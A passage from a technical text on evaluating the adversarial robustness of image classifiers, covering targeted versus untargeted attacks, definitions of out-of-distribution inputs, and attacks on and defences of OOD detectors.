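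Engstrom and colleagues also objected to claiming robustness only against targeted attacks, because a defence that withstands only those is weaker than one that withstands untargeted attacks. They had a related objection to training on attacks towards a random class. Such an attack is optimised to make that class more likely, so it may miss the change that most increases the loss for the correct class, which is the change adversarial training is meant to find.

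### Why untargeted tests aim at targets

A claim of robustness to untargeted attacks depends on the wrong class that is easiest to reach, so testers need an attack that finds that class. An ordinary untargeted attack can move towards a harder one instead. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) explains this with an example similar to the one below.

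Suppose an attacker can change an image only along one line, by an amount δ between −1 and 1. The logit of class A is 2 − δ below that of the correct class, and the logit of class B is 2 + 3δ below it. Class A gets closest at δ = 1, where its logit is still 1 below that of the correct class. At δ = −1, the logit of class B is 1 above that of the correct class, so the attacker can make the model predict class B but not class A.

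An untargeted attack that raises the highest wrong logit relative to the correct one will raise class A's logit from any positive starting point, move to δ = 1 and fail. From a negative starting point, it raises class B's logit and succeeds. It therefore has a 50% chance of success with one random start and 75% with two. An attack aimed at class B moves towards δ = −1 from any starting point, so two runs, one aimed at each class, always succeed.

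Their method, MultiTargeted, applies this to any number of classes. It runs projected gradient descent once or more for each wrong class k, each time maximising

$$f(x+\delta)_k - f(x+\delta)_y .$$

Each run targets one class, but the test is untargeted because any wrong answer counts as a success. Gowal and colleagues proved that one run per wrong class finds the worst perturbation if the logits are linear throughout the perturbation set and the set is convex, as it is for l2 and l-infinity budgets. Each difference between two logits is then linear, so it has no local maxima below the global maximum, although the largest of several such differences can have them, as in the example.

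Another experiment used a million random linear classifiers with three classes. On inputs where an adversarial example existed, the ordinary untargeted attack with two random starts found one 96.2% of the time. This fell to 92.4% when only one of the two wrong classes was within reach. A good defence leaves few classes within reach, so an ordinary untargeted test is more likely to overestimate its robustness.

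Adversarially trained networks are often close to linear around their training images. On CIFAR-10, Gowal and colleagues compared a well-tuned ordinary attack with MultiTargeted, using equal computation for both. The ordinary attack reduced the accuracy of the model of Mądry and colleagues to 44.51%, and MultiTargeted reduced it to 44.05%. For a model trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, the figures were 53.70% and 53.07%. On MNIST, where the network was much less linear, the ordinary attack was slightly stronger, reducing accuracy to 88.21%, compared with 88.43% for MultiTargeted.

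The choice of attack can also change how two models compare. Xie and colleagues built an ImageNet network with extra layers for removing noise, and found that it withstood random targeted attacks better than their standard network. It also did better under ordinary untargeted attacks, but Gowal and colleagues found the two networks about equally robust under the MultiTargeted attack. They suggest that the extra layers reduced the number of classes an attack could reach, which makes failures harder for an ordinary attack to find.

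### The targeted attacks in AutoAttack

AutoAttack, the RobustBench test, uses the same idea. In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) made two of its four attacks target the nine wrong classes that score highest on the original image. These nine are all the wrong classes on CIFAR-10, but fewer than 1% of the wrong classes on ImageNet. The other two attacks are untargeted, and one of them, Square Attack, uses only the model's scores and no gradients. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) uses AutoAttack because its settings are fixed and its attacks are diverse.

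One of the targeted attacks is a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size. For a target k, it maximises the targeted difference of logits ratio (DLR),

$$-\frac{f_y - f_k}{f_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(f_{(3)}+f_{(4)}\right)},$$

where f<sub>(1)</sub> is the highest logit, f<sub>(3)</sub> the third highest and f<sub>(4)</sub> the fourth. The numerator measures how far the target is behind the correct class. The denominator keeps the loss the same if a defence multiplies all its logits by a constant. With cross-entropy, such scaling can make the gradient vanish.

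Croce and Hein tested targeted and untargeted versions of this attack on the same models. Outside MNIST, accuracy was lower under the targeted version in 35 of 36 cases. Among the 24 CIFAR-10 models with a budget of 8/255, the two results differed by one to four percentage points for 16 models and by more than five for seven. On ImageNet with an l-infinity budget of 4/255, accuracy was 32.0% under the untargeted version and 27.7% under the targeted one. The untargeted version was stronger against six of the nine MNIST models.

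The largest difference was for a CIFAR-10 model by Kim and Wang, whose accuracy was 48.4% under the untargeted version and 35.9% under the targeted one. The drop put it below the model by Mądry and colleagues, whose accuracy fell from 46.0% to 44.3%.

Some of this gain may come from extra computation, because the targeted attack had nine runs per image and the untargeted one had five. Gowal and colleagues gave both attacks the same amount of computation, and the targeted attack still did better on CIFAR-10. They also found that, after a point, adding more random starts no longer improved the untargeted attack.

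The loss function can affect measured robustness much more than whether the attack is targeted. For a CIFAR-10 defence by Atzmon and colleagues, Croce and Hein measured 79.7% accuracy under an untargeted attack with cross-entropy, 44.5% with the DLR loss and 41.2% under the targeted DLR attack. Changing the loss lowered accuracy by about 35 points, though the DLR attack also had more random starts, and adding targets lowered it by about three more. Testers can also strengthen an untargeted attack by combining losses. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) switched between losses during a single attack, which lowered robust accuracy by 1 to 1.5 points on average compared with single losses. It concluded that no single loss is reliable enough.

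### When a targeted-only test is enough

Kannan and colleagues used only targeted attacks on ImageNet because they did not consider an untargeted attack meaningful if it only changed the predicted label from one dog breed to another. They cited a recommendation by Athalye and colleagues to report targeted results on ImageNet. Engstrom and colleagues, including Athalye, replied that the advice was for evaluating attacks and did not extend to showing that a defence is secure.

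Random targets are a poor way to address the reasonable objection to counting confused dog breeds. Suppose that, within the budget, an attacker can make the model classify any photograph of a husky as any of ten classes unrelated to dogs. A test that tries one random class out of 999 has about a 1% chance of picking one of those ten. The attack would appear to fail on roughly 99% of huskies, although an attacker free to choose the class would always succeed.

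A tester can instead target every class that is not a dog breed. If that takes too long, the tester can target only the highest-scoring classes, but should exclude dog breeds first, because most of the nine highest-scoring classes for an image of a husky may be other breeds.

Testing a single target is enough when only one output causes harm. If the only danger is that a car misclassifies a stop sign as a speed limit sign, the tester can aim every attack at the speed limit class and report how often the classifier outputs it. Accuracy would be the wrong measure because it also falls when the classifier labels stop signs as yield signs. The attack still has to run long enough to converge, as the re-test of adversarial logit pairing showed.

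The defender could then claim, for example, that the strongest white-box attacks tried made the model classify 3% of stop signs as speed limit signs at a budget of 8/255. That result would not justify a claim of 97% robust accuracy, or a comparison with models on RobustBench, where any wrong answer counts as a failure. If the targets were random, the defender could claim only an average over targets, and should say how they were drawn. Robustness to attacks aimed at the least likely classes supports an even narrower claim, since those are usually among the hardest for an attacker to reach.

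## What out-of-distribution means, and whether adversarial inputs fall under it

Most of the attacks described so far start from an image that the model classifies correctly. Models also fail on inputs that nobody has tampered with, such as photographs of objects absent from the training data. Some researchers treat adversarial inputs as a kind of out-of-distribution (OOD) input and try to use one detector for all OOD inputs. Whether this can work depends partly on what "out-of-distribution" means, and the literature uses three definitions.

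### Support, density and source

Let p(x) be the probability density of the training distribution at input x, which is high where training inputs are common. Under the three definitions, x is out-of-distribution if:

- it lies outside the support, the region where the density is above zero, so that p(x) = 0;
- it has low density, meaning that p(x) is at or below some threshold η;
- it came from a different distribution, with density q.

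*Evaluating Out-of-Distribution Detectors Through Adversarial Generation of Outliers* (2022) points out that the first two coincide when η is zero. The third is broader. In *Learning to Extrapolate* (2023), test data that cover the same region as the training data, but in different proportions, are out-of-distribution but not "out-of-support".

The definitions can disagree, as two normal distributions from *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) show. The training inputs are single numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the other source has mean 2 and the same standard deviation. The inputs −3 and 1.5 are both inside the training distribution's support, because a normal density never reaches zero. The training density p is 0.004 at −3 and 0.13 at 1.5, so a threshold of 0.05 makes only −3 out-of-distribution. But −3 is about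 3,000 times as likely under the training distribution as under the other one, while 1.5 is 2.7 times as likely under the other. To judge which source an input came from, a detector needs the ratio q(x)/p(x), where q is the other source's density, and p(x) alone does not determine that ratio.

Density also depends on how the data are recorded. Suppose brightness x lies between 0 and 1 with density 2x, so that an input of 0.1 has density 0.2 and an input of 0.9 has density 1.8. If an engineer stores x² instead of x, the density is 1 everywhere and no input is more unusual than another. If the engineer stores x⁴, the order reverses, with a density of 50 for the first input and 0.6 for the second. All three versions contain the same information. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) showed that such rescalings exist very generally, so knowing p exactly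 is not enough on its own to settle which inputs are outliers. Rescaling does not affect the support or the ratio q(x)/p(x).

*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for OOD detectors, notes that even the founding papers lacked a formal definition, and proposes one. Roughly, a distribution q is out-of-distribution relative to a distribution p if nearly all of q's probability lies in a region to which p gives essentially none. This is close to the support definition, but it applies to whole distributions instead of single inputs. The two normal distributions above don't meet this definition because they overlap.

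In practice nobody knows p. The defender has a finite training set, which may have what *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) calls "holes", such as breeds missing from a collection of cats and dogs. A photograph of a missing breed falls outside the collection, but it still fits the label "cat" or "dog".

### Semantic and covariate shift

*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) classifies shifts using the joint distribution P(X, Y) of inputs and labels. In a covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y) does not, as when a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs receives a cartoon of a cat. In a semantic shift, P(Y) changes too because new classes appear, as when the same classifier receives a picture of an aeroplane and neither of its labels is correct.

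*Out-of-Distribution Data* (Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues, 2024), a survey of work on both OOD and adversarial inputs, arranges distribution shifts along two axes. On the covariate axis, adversarial examples are closest to the training data because their changes are imperceptible, while changes of style and domain are farther away. The semantic axis runs from near OOD, where the unknown class resembles a known one, to far OOD. An input can shift along both axes. For example, a picture of an unknown object may also carry a perturbation meant to get it past an OOD detector.

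Karunanayake and colleagues add that malicious intent sets adversarial perturbations apart from other covariate shifts. Their covariate axis therefore combines two criteria, the size of the change and the reason for it, which can lead to different classifications. For example, an attacker's stickers on a stop sign are malicious, but they are as visible as many changes of style.

The border between near and far OOD also varies. In *OpenOOD* (2022), the benchmark's first version, near-OOD images differ only in their classes, while far-OOD images also look obviously different. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, small photographs of other objects are near, and handwritten digits and house numbers are far. Zhang and colleagues kept a grouping by content for CIFAR-10 but found it too ambiguous for ImageNet's thousand classes, where they instead grouped datasets by how well existing detectors did on them.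 Detectors' better results on far-OOD data under that grouping therefore follow partly from how the groups were defined.

When OOD inputs are grouped as near or far by their content, far ones are not always easier to detect. Detectors are usually compared by AUROC, the probability that a detector rates a random OOD input as more unusual than a random in-distribution one, so guessing scores 50%. For a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a standard baseline that uses only the highest softmax probability scored 80.3% on near OOD and 77.8% on far OOD.

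### Related tasks

Several research fields deal with shifted inputs and require different responses to them. The examples are from the surveys by Yang and colleagues and by Karunanayake and colleagues.

| Task | What may change | Correct response | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| OOD detection | Usually the classes | Reject unknown classes and classify the rest | A car trained on city streets recognises that off-road terrain is unfamiliar |
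| Open-set recognition | The classes | Reject unknown classes and classify the rest | A system that identifies websites from their traffic marks a new site as unknown |
| Anomaly detection | Classes or appearance | Flag any departure from a defined normal, without sorting the normal inputs | An inspection system flags a defective product |
| Domain generalisation | Appearance only | Classify correctly | A car trained in one city drives well in another |

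Yang and colleagues conclude that OOD detection and open-set recognition address the same problem and differ mainly by convention. Researchers in open-set recognition usually split one dataset, for example by training on six of the ten digits and testing on the other four. In OOD detection, they usually take the unfamiliar inputs from other datasets.

OOD detection and domain generalisation can conflict. Zhang and colleagues count a blurry dog as in-distribution, because a classifier should still recognise it as a dog. Yang and colleagues allow exceptions, such as a medical system that should reject anything unlike its training data. Training for rejection can also harm generalisation. When Li and colleagues trained a network to be uncertain about a set of outliers, its accuracy under covariate shift fell by more than 10%.

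If OOD detection means finding new classes, an ideal detector should accept a slightly perturbed stop sign, because it is still a stop sign, and the classifier should label it correctly. *ImageNet-OOD* (2023) distinguishes this task from failure detection, in which a detector may also reject a covariate-shifted image that the classifier gets wrong. Under this distinction, stopping adversarial examples is a failure detection task.

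### The argument that adversarial inputs are out-of-distribution

The argument runs as follows:

1. Training data contain no crafted perturbations.
2. The attacker's procedure therefore defines a distribution other than the training distribution.
3. A good OOD detector would therefore catch adversarial inputs.

#### Perturbations and the training data

Natural images are thought to lie on a thin, low-dimensional surface, called the data manifold, within the space of all possible pixel values. Random pixels, for instance, almost never form a letter. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, tested whether attacks leave this surface. They built a set of letters by shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating characters from 1,000 fonts, so they knew exactly which images the process could produce. After attacking their classifiers with projected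 gradient descent, they searched for the nearest possible letter to each adversarial example. The nearest letter was almost always the original image, so the attack had moved nearly at right angles to the manifold. *GeoDetect* (2026) reports that perturbed images also leave the manifold of clean data in models that combine vision and language.

An attack does not have to leave the manifold, however. Stutz and colleagues also looked for adversarial examples by changing the settings that generate a letter, such as its rotation, instead of its pixels. They required that the original label y remain the most probable one under the true distribution:

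$$f(\tilde{x}) \neq y \quad\text{and}\quad p(y \mid \tilde{x}) > p(y' \mid \tilde{x}) \;\text{ for all } y' \neq y .$$

Such examples were much harder to find, but they existed. In other datasets, they included a handwritten 8 without its tail and a pullover without its collar. The researchers had to approximate the manifold for those datasets with generative models, so some of these examples may lie slightly off it, unlike the letters made from fonts.

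Being off the manifold is also weak evidence of an attack. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, point out that minor noise is likely to move an image off it too. A detector that rejected everything off the manifold might reject a slightly grainy photograph.

Adversarial training also makes the first premise false, but it does not remove the errors. The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained this way still misclassified half the test images under the attack used in training.

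#### The attacker's distribution

If an attacker draws images from p and perturbs them, the results follow some distribution q, which will almost always differ from p. But an attacker can also submit unaltered inputs. Suppose a classifier errs on 5% of ordinary inputs and the attacker submits only those, in the proportions in which they occur. Then

$$q(x) = \frac{p(x)}{0.05} = 20\,p(x)$$

on the inputs that the classifier gets wrong, and q(x) = 0 elsewhere. The second premise holds, since q differs from p, but every submitted input lies inside the support and may have a high density. To tell q from p, a detector would have to recognise the classifier's own mistakes.

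The attacker's distribution q can also change. A defender who has learned to recognise one q may face another as soon as the attacker changes the procedure, for example to attack the detector itself.

#### What detectors can recognise

Even without an attacker, a good detector would miss many OOD inputs. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a generative model that computes the density of an image, on CIFAR-10 and then gave it photographs of house numbers. The table shows the average bits per dimension, where a lower figure means a higher density.

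| Training data | Test images from the same dataset | Images from another dataset |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.46 | 2.39 (house numbers) |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 2.96 | 1.83 (handwritten digits) |

In both cases, the model gave a higher density to images from the dataset it was not trained on. Each CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions, so the difference adds up to about 3,300 bits per image. Two other kinds of generative model behaved the same way. However, a model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher density. Nalisnick and colleagues did not test adversarial perturbations, but a rule that misses house numbers gives little reason to expect that it would catch much smaller changes.

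Better generative models have not solved this. Li and colleagues found that a Diffusion Transformer, a more recent design, can also fail badly. In another test, they fitted a density model to the features that a network computes from ImageNet images. OOD detection improved steadily as they deliberately made the fit worse.

Many detectors use a classifier instead of a density model, and flag inputs with unusual features or uncertain labels. Li and colleagues argue that neither property is the same as coming from another distribution. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and tested it on dogs. Because the network had not been trained to tell cats from dogs, its features for the two overlapped heavily, and a detector based on distance between features had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing.

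Unusual features can still reveal some attacks. *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts* (2026) detects adversarial examples this way and matches or exceeds earlier detectors in simpler settings, such as the fast gradient sign method on CIFAR-10. This supports the conclusion that a detector can catch particular attacks that leave a recognisable trace, which is narrower than the argument's conclusion.

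### Limits on learning to detect

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, studied whether any algorithm can learn OOD detection from in-distribution data alone. They call the task learnable for a collection of pairs of in-distribution and OOD distributions if one algorithm approaches the best achievable error on every pair as its training set grows. If the collection includes all pairs, even those that overlap, the task is not learnable except in trivial cases. This is unsurprising, because overlapping distributions can produce the same input.

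The second result concerns pairs whose supports do not overlap. A perfect rule exists for each such pair, but the task is still not learnable if the detector comes from a family of limited complexity that can accept infinitely many different inputs. Ordinary neural networks usually have limited complexity in this sense. Learning fails because a finite training set leaves gaps, and the data do not show whether a gap belongs to the training distribution or to the other one.

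The result depends on the number of possible inputs being infinite. Fang and colleagues proved that detection is learnable under some conditions when the number is finite. Digital images are finite in number, but there are 256<sup>3072</sup> possible CIFAR-10 images, so this is little practical help. They also found that conditions are favourable for detection when OOD images differ clearly from the training images in both class and style. They conclude that no single detector should be expected to work everywhere.

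Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relaxed the definition of learnability by letting the necessary number of training examples depend on the distributions. Even then, separate supports were not enough, which disproved a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. But detection became learnable if the supports were more than a fixed distance τ apart, or if they were separate and the densities on one side were sufficiently smooth. The paper suggests that practical detectors may succeed because benchmarks have such properties and the samples are "average-case".

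Adversarial examples do not meet the fixed-gap condition. An attacker with a budget of ε can move an ordinary image by at most ε, but a much smaller change may be enough if the classifier only just gets the image right. There is therefore no minimum distance between adversarial examples and ordinary images. On-manifold examples and unaltered photographs lie inside the support. However, the theorems do not rule out detecting one particular attack, since a defender who has samples of its output can train an ordinary two-class classifier on clean and attacked images.

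### Hard cases

| Case | Does the model know the class? | Is the input unlike the training data? | Did an adversary choose it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A stop sign with stickers | Yes | Depends on whether the data include defaced signs | Yes |
| An unrecognisable pattern that a classifier labels "television" | No | Yes | Yes |
| An unaltered test photograph that fools a model | Yes | No | Only if someone picked it to cause the error |
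| A white trailer that a car takes for sky | Probably | Unclear without the training data | No |

A vandal who has never heard of image classifiers might put the same sticker strips on the same sign as an attacker. The photograph and the error would be identical and only the purpose would differ, so no detector that sees only the photograph can tell the two cases apart.

An unrecognisable pattern has no correct class, so the shift is semantic and the only right response is to reject the input. The pattern is an adversarial input if someone made it to fool the model, but it is not an adversarial example in the narrower sense. In *A New Type of Adversarial Examples*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) made related inputs by changing images greatly while keeping the model's answer the same. These inputs were spread widely across the input space, so a defender cannot expect misleading inputs to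 lie only near real images.

A test image from the same source as the training data is not out-of-distribution merely because the model gets it wrong. If an attacker searches a large collection for such errors and submits one, the unaltered image becomes an adversarial input. Unaltered photographs can also be out-of-distribution. Li and colleagues found that detectors based on a classifier's uncertainty did little better than chance at separating pictures of striped textures from ordinary ImageNet images.

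Karunanayake and colleagues describe a fatal crash in Florida in May 2016, in which a Tesla on autopilot mistook the white side of a trailer for the bright sky. They call this a "natural adversarial example". Nobody had chosen the trailer's colour to deceive the car, so the image was not an adversarial input in the sense used here. NIST's taxonomy also excludes failures that no adversary caused. The camera could have recorded the same image in an attack if someone had painted the trailer to match the sky.

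### Average-case and worst-case error

Whether an input shows a known class, lies in the support or has a high density depends on the input and the training distribution. Whether it is adversarial depends on how it came to reach the model. An adversary can make a rare error common by submitting the same kind of input repeatedly, and can search for errors that ordinary use would almost never produce. The relevant error rates are therefore different:

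$$\text{average case: } \Pr\left[f(x) \neq y\right], \qquad \text{worst case: } \Pr\left[\exists\,\delta \in \Delta : f(x+\delta) \neq y\right].$$

Both probabilities are over ordinary inputs x and their labels y, and Δ is the set of allowed changes. The worst-case error is one minus the true robust accuracy.

Suppose that, for every image, one in a million allowed changes causes an error. A tester who tries 1,000 random changes per image will find an error on about 0.1% of images. An attacker who follows the gradient may find one on every image, which would make the robust accuracy zero. Testing more images would make the tester's estimate more precise without bringing it closer to the attacker's result.

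To measure average-case error, a tester therefore needs representative samples of the conditions the model will meet, including natural shifts such as fog or a new camera. Measuring worst-case error requires a threat model and the strongest available search within it. An OOD detector's AUROC on a fixed set of house-number images is an average-case result, no matter how much the images differ from the training data.

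Reducing one kind of error may not reduce the other. When Stutz and colleagues increased the number of training images from 250 to as many as 40,000, test error and the success rate of attacks confined to the manifold both fell. The success rate of ordinary attacks barely changed unless they also used adversarial training.

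## Detecting out-of-distribution inputs when an attacker interferes

Many systems put an OOD detector in front of a classifier. The classifier labels the inputs that the detector accepts, and the system deals with the rest in some other way, for example by asking a person. An attacker can make such a system fail at three points:

- The attacker alters an OOD input so that the detector accepts it. In an example from Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *ATOM*, slight changes to a photograph of a mailbox get it past the detector of a traffic-sign system, and the classifier labels it as a speed limit of 70.
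- The attacker alters a normal (in-distribution) input so that the detector rejects it. A car might hand control to its driver because it no longer recognises a stop sign.
- The attacker alters a normal input so that the classifier mislabels it, and the detector accepts it anyway.

Most detectors compute a score S(x) that is higher for inputs that look normal, and accept an input if the score reaches a threshold. To attack the detector, projected gradient descent follows the gradient of this score instead of the classifier's loss:

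$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} \pm \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x S(x^{t})\right).$$

The attacker uses the plus sign to get an OOD input accepted and the minus sign to get a normal one rejected. With only two classes, targeted and untargeted attacks have the same goal. The attacker still has to adapt the attack to each detector's score. *HALO* (2025) describes such attacks on ATOM and ATD, two detectors explained below.

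### Robust detection and unified robustness

Karunanayake and colleagues call a detector g robust if, for every input x and every change δ within the budget,

$$g(x+\delta) = \begin{cases} 1 \text{ (accept)} & \text{if } x \text{ is in-distribution,} \\ 0 \text{ (reject)} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The correct answer depends on x before the change. The detector must therefore accept an altered stop sign and reject an altered mailbox.

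No detector can meet this condition for a normal image and an OOD image that are within 2ε of each other. The image halfway between them is an allowed version of both, so the detector would have to both accept and reject it.

Unified robustness combines resistance to misclassification with detection of unaltered OOD inputs. For a classifier f and a detector g, it requires

$$f(x+\delta) = f(x) \text{ for every allowed } \delta, \qquad g(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x \text{ is in-distribution,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

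The detector's condition contains no δ, so a system can have unified robustness even if a tiny change to the mailbox gets it past the detector. A system can also have a robust detector but a classifier that any small perturbation fools.

Karunanayake and colleagues also include methods that detect adversarial and OOD inputs in the same way. For these methods, rejecting an altered stop sign is a success, whereas in robust detection it is an error. Li, Chang and Chen (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, object that treating attacked normal images as OOD causes unnecessary alarms. The argument for a single method is that it is simpler to maintain and secure than two separate defences, though some methods need different parameters for the two tasks.

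### AUROC and the false-positive rate

To compute AUROC, a tester compares every normal input with every OOD input and calculates how often the normal one scores higher. Suppose three normal images score 9, 7 and 4, and two OOD images score 6 and 2. The detector ranks five of the six pairs correctly, so its AUROC is 83%. If an attacker raises the OOD scores to 8 and 5, only three pairs remain in the right order and the AUROC falls to 50%, no better than guessing. It drops to 0% if every OOD image scores higher than every normal one. The defender could not fix this by reversing the detector's decisions, because the detector would then be wrong about unaltered images.

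The false-positive rate at 95% true positives, or FPR95, is the share of OOD inputs that a detector accepts as normal when its threshold is set to accept 95% of normal inputs. A "positive" here is an input that the detector accepts as normal. Suppose a tester has 1,000 normal images and 400 OOD images, and sets the threshold to accept 950 of the normal ones. If the detector also accepts 60 of the OOD images, the FPR95 is 15%. If an attacker alters the OOD images so that the detector accepts 380 of them, the FPR95 rises to 95%. An attacker can also raise the rate by altering the normal images so that their scores fall. The tester must then lower the threshold to keep accepting 950 of them, and more OOD images pass.

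As with robust accuracy, an attack gives an upper bound on a detector's worst-case AUROC and a proof gives a lower bound.

### Standard detectors under attack

In *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, Fort (2022) attacked detectors that were as good as people at telling CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10 images. Most used a Vision Transformer, a large network pre-trained on many images and trained further on CIFAR-100.

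One detector simply used the highest softmax probability as its score. Another used the Mahalanobis distance, which depends on the features z that the network computes just before its final layer. The defender calculates the mean feature vector μ<sub>k</sub> of each class and a covariance matrix Σ shared by all classes, and then measures the distance to the nearest class:

$$M(x) = \min_k\,(z-\mu_k)^{T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_k).$$

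A large distance suggests an OOD input. The relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to the whole training set, so it measures how much better the input fits one class than the training data in general. The fourth detector used CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to compare each image with the class names of both datasets.

Fort altered 128 CIFAR-10 images by up to 1/255 per value to make them look normal.

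| Detector's score | AUROC without attack | AUROC under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 94.3% | 27.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 98.0% | 41.3% |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 97.1% | 71.8% |
| CLIP | 94.7% | below 10% |

The detectors were no more robust on OOD images that looked very different from the training data. On images of house numbers, the attack reduced the AUROC of the Mahalanobis detector from 99.4% to 34.5%, and of the relative version from 97.2% to 43.2%. On CIFAR-10 images, averaging the scores of two networks gave the relative version an AUROC of 78.6% under attack, compared with about 69% for either network alone.

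These results depend heavily on where the attacker can interfere. The network takes images of 384 by 384 pixels, so Fort enlarged the 32-by-32 originals and let the attack change all 442,368 values of the enlarged images. When the attack could change only the 3,072 values of the original, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC fell only to 93.1% and the relative version's to 90.1%. This fits the linear explanation of Goodfellow and colleagues, in which the effect of a fixed l-infinity budget grows with the number of inputs. Restricting the attack also reversed the ranking of the two detectors, so the relative distance is not always more robust.

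In *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) used a larger budget of 8/255 and attacked both normal and OOD images. They trained on CIFAR-10 and averaged the results over eight OOD datasets. A Vision Transformer with the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 99.5% without an attack and 0.0% when both kinds of image were attacked. Even detectors designed to be robust mostly did worse than guessing.

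According to the paper, earlier tests missed this because some used budgets as small as 1/255, some left the normal images unaltered, and some attacked the classifier instead of the detector. The defence OSAD, for example, had an AUROC of 81.3% when the attack was aimed at its classifier but 54.4% when aimed at the detector.

### Adversarial training on outliers

A defender can train a network to give low-confidence predictions on OOD inputs by including some, called outliers, in the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) gave a theoretical reason for doing this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. They proved that, under a mild condition, scaling up almost any input far enough makes a common kind of network predict some class with nearly 100% confidence. The theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values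 have a maximum, but networks also give confident predictions on unfamiliar images.

Their method, adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET), uses noise as outliers:

1. Create noise images, half by shuffling the pixels of training images and half by choosing pixel values at random. Blur them and stretch the contrast.
2. For each noise image, use projected gradient descent to find the nearby version that makes the network most confident in any class.
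3. Update the network to reduce that confidence, while also training it in the ordinary way on labelled images.

With z for a noise image and p<sub>k</sub>(u) for the probability that the network gives class k on input u, the objective is

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L(\theta,x,y)\right] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\max_{\|u-z\|_\infty \leq \varepsilon}\;\max_k\,\log p_k(u)\right].$$

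Hein and colleagues set ε to 0.3, almost ten times the usual 8/255. They could use such a large value because altered noise still looks like noise, whereas changing a photograph that much might change its correct label. Without step 2, the network still made high-confidence predictions for images close to the noise.

ATOM, a method by Chen and colleagues, uses real photographs as outliers and adds an extra class for them. The probability the network assigns to this class is the OOD score. Most randomly drawn outliers are too easy to teach the network much, so the defender takes the following steps before each pass through the training data:

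1. Draw 400,000 candidates from a large collection of small photographs.
2. Sort them by the current network's OOD score, starting with those that look most normal.
3. Skip the first 50,000 and keep the next 100,000. (These are the CIFAR-10 settings; for CIFAR-100 the defender skips 200,000.)
4. Train on normal images with their labels and on the selected outliers with the extra class as their label, altering half of the outliers with projected gradient descent.

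Chen and colleagues compared ATOM with Outlier Exposure, which trains on unaltered outliers, and with a version of ACET that used randomly drawn photographs. They attacked only the OOD images, using an l-infinity attack and a "corruption" attack. The corruption attack makes 75 versions of an image with effects such as blur or noise and submits the one that the detector scores as most normal. The table gives the FPR95.

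| Training data and method | No attack | Corruption | l-infinity | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Outlier Exposure | 3.7% | 56.3% | 99.9% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10, ACET | 12.3% | 66.9% | 74.5% | 96.9% |
| CIFAR-10, ATOM | 1.7% | 25.3% | 20.6% | 38.9% |
| CIFAR-100, ATOM | 32.3% | 93.2% | 38.7% | 93.4% |

Both parts of ATOM helped lower the rate. Under the l-infinity attack on CIFAR-10, it was about 24 points higher with randomly chosen outliers and about 79 points higher without adversarial training.

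ATOM trains the network to reject altered outliers but not to accept altered normal images. When Azizmalayeri and colleagues attacked only the normal images, ATOM's AUROC fell from 98.3% to 15.6%. Their method, the adversarially trained discriminator (ATD), trains against attacks on both normal images and outliers. It passes features from an adversarially trained classifier to a small network, the discriminator, which outputs the probability that the input is normal. The discriminator learns from attacked normal images, attacked photographs of food that serve as outliers, and artificial features from a generator trained to make the discriminator classify them as normal.

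| AUROC on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 | No attack | Normal images attacked | OOD images attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOM | 98.3% | 15.6% | 44.7% | 6.7% |
| ATD | 94.3% | 83.7% | 86.2% | 69.3% |

ATOM's AUROC differs between the two papers even when only OOD images are attacked (88.9% and 44.7%). The papers used different OOD datasets, and Azizmalayeri and colleagues ran 100 attack steps, so the difference could come from the data, the strength of the attack or the model's training.

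The last column is lower partly because attacking both kinds of image effectively doubles the attacker's budget. Training against one kind of attack can also make the other easier. In a two-dimensional example, Azizmalayeri and colleagues showed that training on attacked outliers tightens the boundary around the normal data, which makes it easier for an attacker to push normal inputs outside it.

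### Certified detection

*Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) introduces GOOD, a certified defence for OOD detection based on interval bound propagation. The defender passes the whole range of allowed values for each pixel through the network. If one unit computes 2a − b, where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. Repeating this layer by layer gives an upper bound on the network's confidence that holds for every allowed version of the image. GOOD trains the network to make this bound low on outliers.

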